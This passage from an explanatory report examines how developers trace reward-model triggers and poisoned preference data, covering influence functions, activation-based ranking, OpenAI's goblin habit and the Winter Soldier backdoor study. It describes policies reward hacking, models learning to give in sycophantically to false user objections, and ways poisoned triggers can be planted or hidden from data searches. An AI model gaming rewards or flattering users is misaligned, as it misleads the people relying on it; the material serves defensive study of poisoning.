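Retraining without the suspect data requires a list of suspects. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, ranked the training examples of a reward model built on Llama 3. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example counted for slightly more in training. For an example d, it is

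I(d) = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

where L_val is the model's loss on a set of reliable comparisons, ℓ(d) is its loss on the example, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. An example with a high score makes the model worse on the reliable comparisons.

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one experiment they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour long responses, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The method had an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The method is therefore useful for choosing examples to inspect, but too inaccurate to justify blaming a particular annotator. Its AUC fell to 0.620 when the reliable comparisons came from a different dataset.

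To look for the source of a trigger, the developer could build the reliable set from pairs in which a good answer should beat a bad answer that contains the trigger string. Min and colleagues did not try this.

Xiao and Aranguri instead compared activations. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's average activations on the rejected response from those on the accepted one. This gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated a similar difference between harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts, then ranked the 378,341 training pairs by how closely their directions matched it. The ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an LLM judge.

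Gradient methods have done less well in some tests with planted behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Gradient methods were poor at finding them, while a method based on the model's internal representations found them almost perfectly. In Nautiyal's experiment, gradient methods were more than four times better than chance at locating the responses with extra reward. But ranking by gradient size, with no information about "QZXBT", matched or beat the best of them in two of three runs. The methods had mostly identified the steps in which the policy learned a lot, rather than the responses that taught it the habit.

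A method can also trace an attack without being able to recognise one. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, trace insecure code from a poisoned model back to its fine-tuning data. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour, a search finds similar training files, and the language model then identifies those with the same flaw. The method can find a few dozen poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. However, Gao and colleagues assume that an attack has happened and set aside other causes, such as imbalanced data. The method would have no basis for distinguishing honest code with the same flaw from poisoned code.

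### Suspicious data without an attacker

Xiao and Aranguri found mislabelled data in OLMo 2's preference pairs but no deliberate injection. The labels came from an automated process in which GPT-4o graded responses from 20 language models. Many of the highest-ranked pairs still looked like poison, because the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Rando and Tramèr's simulated attacker reversed preferences in the same way, but also added "SUDO" to the request.

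Retraining confirmed the cause. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the rate of harmful responses to prompts with the extra instruction from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs reduced it only to 6.7%. Reversing the labels of the highest-ranked pairs reduced the rate to 1.7%. Reversing random labels also reduced it, to 5.0%, so part of that improvement did not depend on which pairs were chosen.

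Some of the 20 models had supplied far more of the suspicious accepted responses than others. Removing all data from the four most overrepresented models lowered the rate to as little as 1.2%, depending on the ranking method. An investigator with only this result might have accused the suppliers of those four models. Data from those models had contributed to the fault, but GPT-4o had made the wrong choices between responses.

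In other cases, no individual example looks wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied why OLMo 3 gives up correct answers when a user objects. The rate of giving in rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false objection. Removing up to 60,000 examples chosen by Xiao and Aranguri's method had little effect.

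The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. In half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on this half produced a rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the accepted and rejected responses swapped produced 0.6%. An attacker could choose a pair of models for this purpose and the examples would look the same, so only evidence about why someone chose those models could show intent.

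Searching the data for the trigger can also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts that appeared nowhere in the training data, by adding other text that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They studied pretraining, not reward models, but their experiment shows that a string's absence from the data doesn't rule out planting.

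### How OpenAI traced its goblins

The clearest public account of tracing a rewarded habit is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit grew in later models, and OpenAI then found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

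OpenAI next compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it. Many examples in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data also contained the words. OpenAI thinks training new models on old outputs reinforced the habit.

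This evidence makes the Nerdy reward a convincing source, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only that reward removed. Responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word or the style. Scoring pairs of responses that differed only in the word "goblin" would have helped distinguish these explanations.

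OpenAI could examine its own reward signals, prompts, training outputs and fine-tuning data. Someone outside the company would have seen only a model with an odd preference for one word, and a planted habit could look the same. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes a contrasting case, in which xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification". The chatbot's outputs alone can't confirm that explanation, because they don't show who changed what or with whose permission.

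Useful records for a reward model would list the supplier, annotator and date for each example, and the account that made each later change. If one annotator made all the suspicious labels, the developer can question that person. The annotator may have been honest but careless, or someone else may have used the account.

### When an exploit has more than one cause

A reward exploit can be partly planted and partly accidental. Someone could leave a clean judge unchanged and poison the policy's fine-tuning data with a string that the judge already accepts. The seeding experiments by Lyu and colleagues show that this can work. A developer who tested only the judge would find an accidental flaw and might miss the poisoned data.

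An attacker might also strengthen an existing trigger. If a judge accepted "Solution" for 40% of questions before the attack and 90% after it, the attack raised the acceptance rate by 50 percentage points. The developer can measure this increase only by comparing the judge with a version trained without the poisoned data.

Annotators can unintentionally have much the same effect as an attacker. Min and colleagues asked people to review 100 comparisons from Anthropic's original data that their length test had ranked as most harmful. The reviewers judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample. When annotators' labelling habits might explain a trigger, the developer could ask them why they preferred those responses, or have other people label the same pairs.

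Published master keys could also get into later training data. Papers, test sets and discussions quote the strings, sometimes next to the YES they received. A developer might also train a new judge on an old one's verdicts, including its mistakes on empty responses. This resembles the feedback loop OpenAI describes, except that the reused material would be grades. The data would then contain the string with the wrong label, even though no one intended to create a trigger. A model whose training data predates a master key's publication can't have learned it from the published list. However, dates can't rule out an attacker who deliberately chose a published string.

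### The costs of being wrong

Blaming an attacker for an accidental flaw can ruin an innocent annotator's reputation or end a good supplier's contract. It may also leave the cause in place. For example, if the OLMo 2 developers had dismissed a supplier, GPT-4o could have kept making the same mistakes with someone else's responses. An attacker could also take advantage of hasty accusations by planting examples in a rival's data.

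Dismissing a planted trigger as a quirk leaves the attacker free to use it or to poison the next dataset. Other triggers may also remain in the model, since one attack can plant several.

The developer doesn't need to believe that an attack is likely before investigating. If an investigation costs C, would reliably find an attack, and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth doing when

P(poisoned) × L > C

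At the 1.1% probability from the first Bayesian calculation, investigating is worthwhile only if the loss it could prevent is at least 90 times its cost. Checking who supplied a few hundred examples could easily meet that condition if the judge will be used to train an important model. An accusation needs much stronger evidence, because a false one harms someone else.

### Does the origin matter?

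Developers should arguably fix a judge that has a trigger, whatever the trigger's origin. A judge that accepts "Solution" gives bad rewards whether or not someone planted the trigger, and the developer can test a repair without knowing who caused the problem. Waiting for proof of an attack, which might never come, would leave the judge unreliable.

The developer may need to know the cause even if there was no attacker. OpenAI found the source of the goblin habit only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and that model had the habit too. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction against the habit. In training, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data.

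Repairing the known triggers may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at known exploits to a training set of about 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, but the policy still learned to exploit it. The policy's reward kept rising while its score on a separate test rose and then fell. This happened with no suggestion of an attack, so a developer should look for further triggers after any repair.

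How a developer should respond to an exploit depends partly on whether someone planted it. If a supplier planted the trigger, removing that one string would not be enough. The developer would need to review everything else from that supplier, including data already used in other models, and might have to discard a judge that passes every available test. If the cause was an honest labelling mistake, it might be enough to correct the affected examples and improve the instructions to annotators. Intent may also affect who has to pay for the damage, although a supplier could be liable for carelessness too.

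The developer can therefore start repairing the judge and preserving the training records as soon as someone confirms the exploit. Ending a contract or making an accusation can wait for evidence about who added the data and why.
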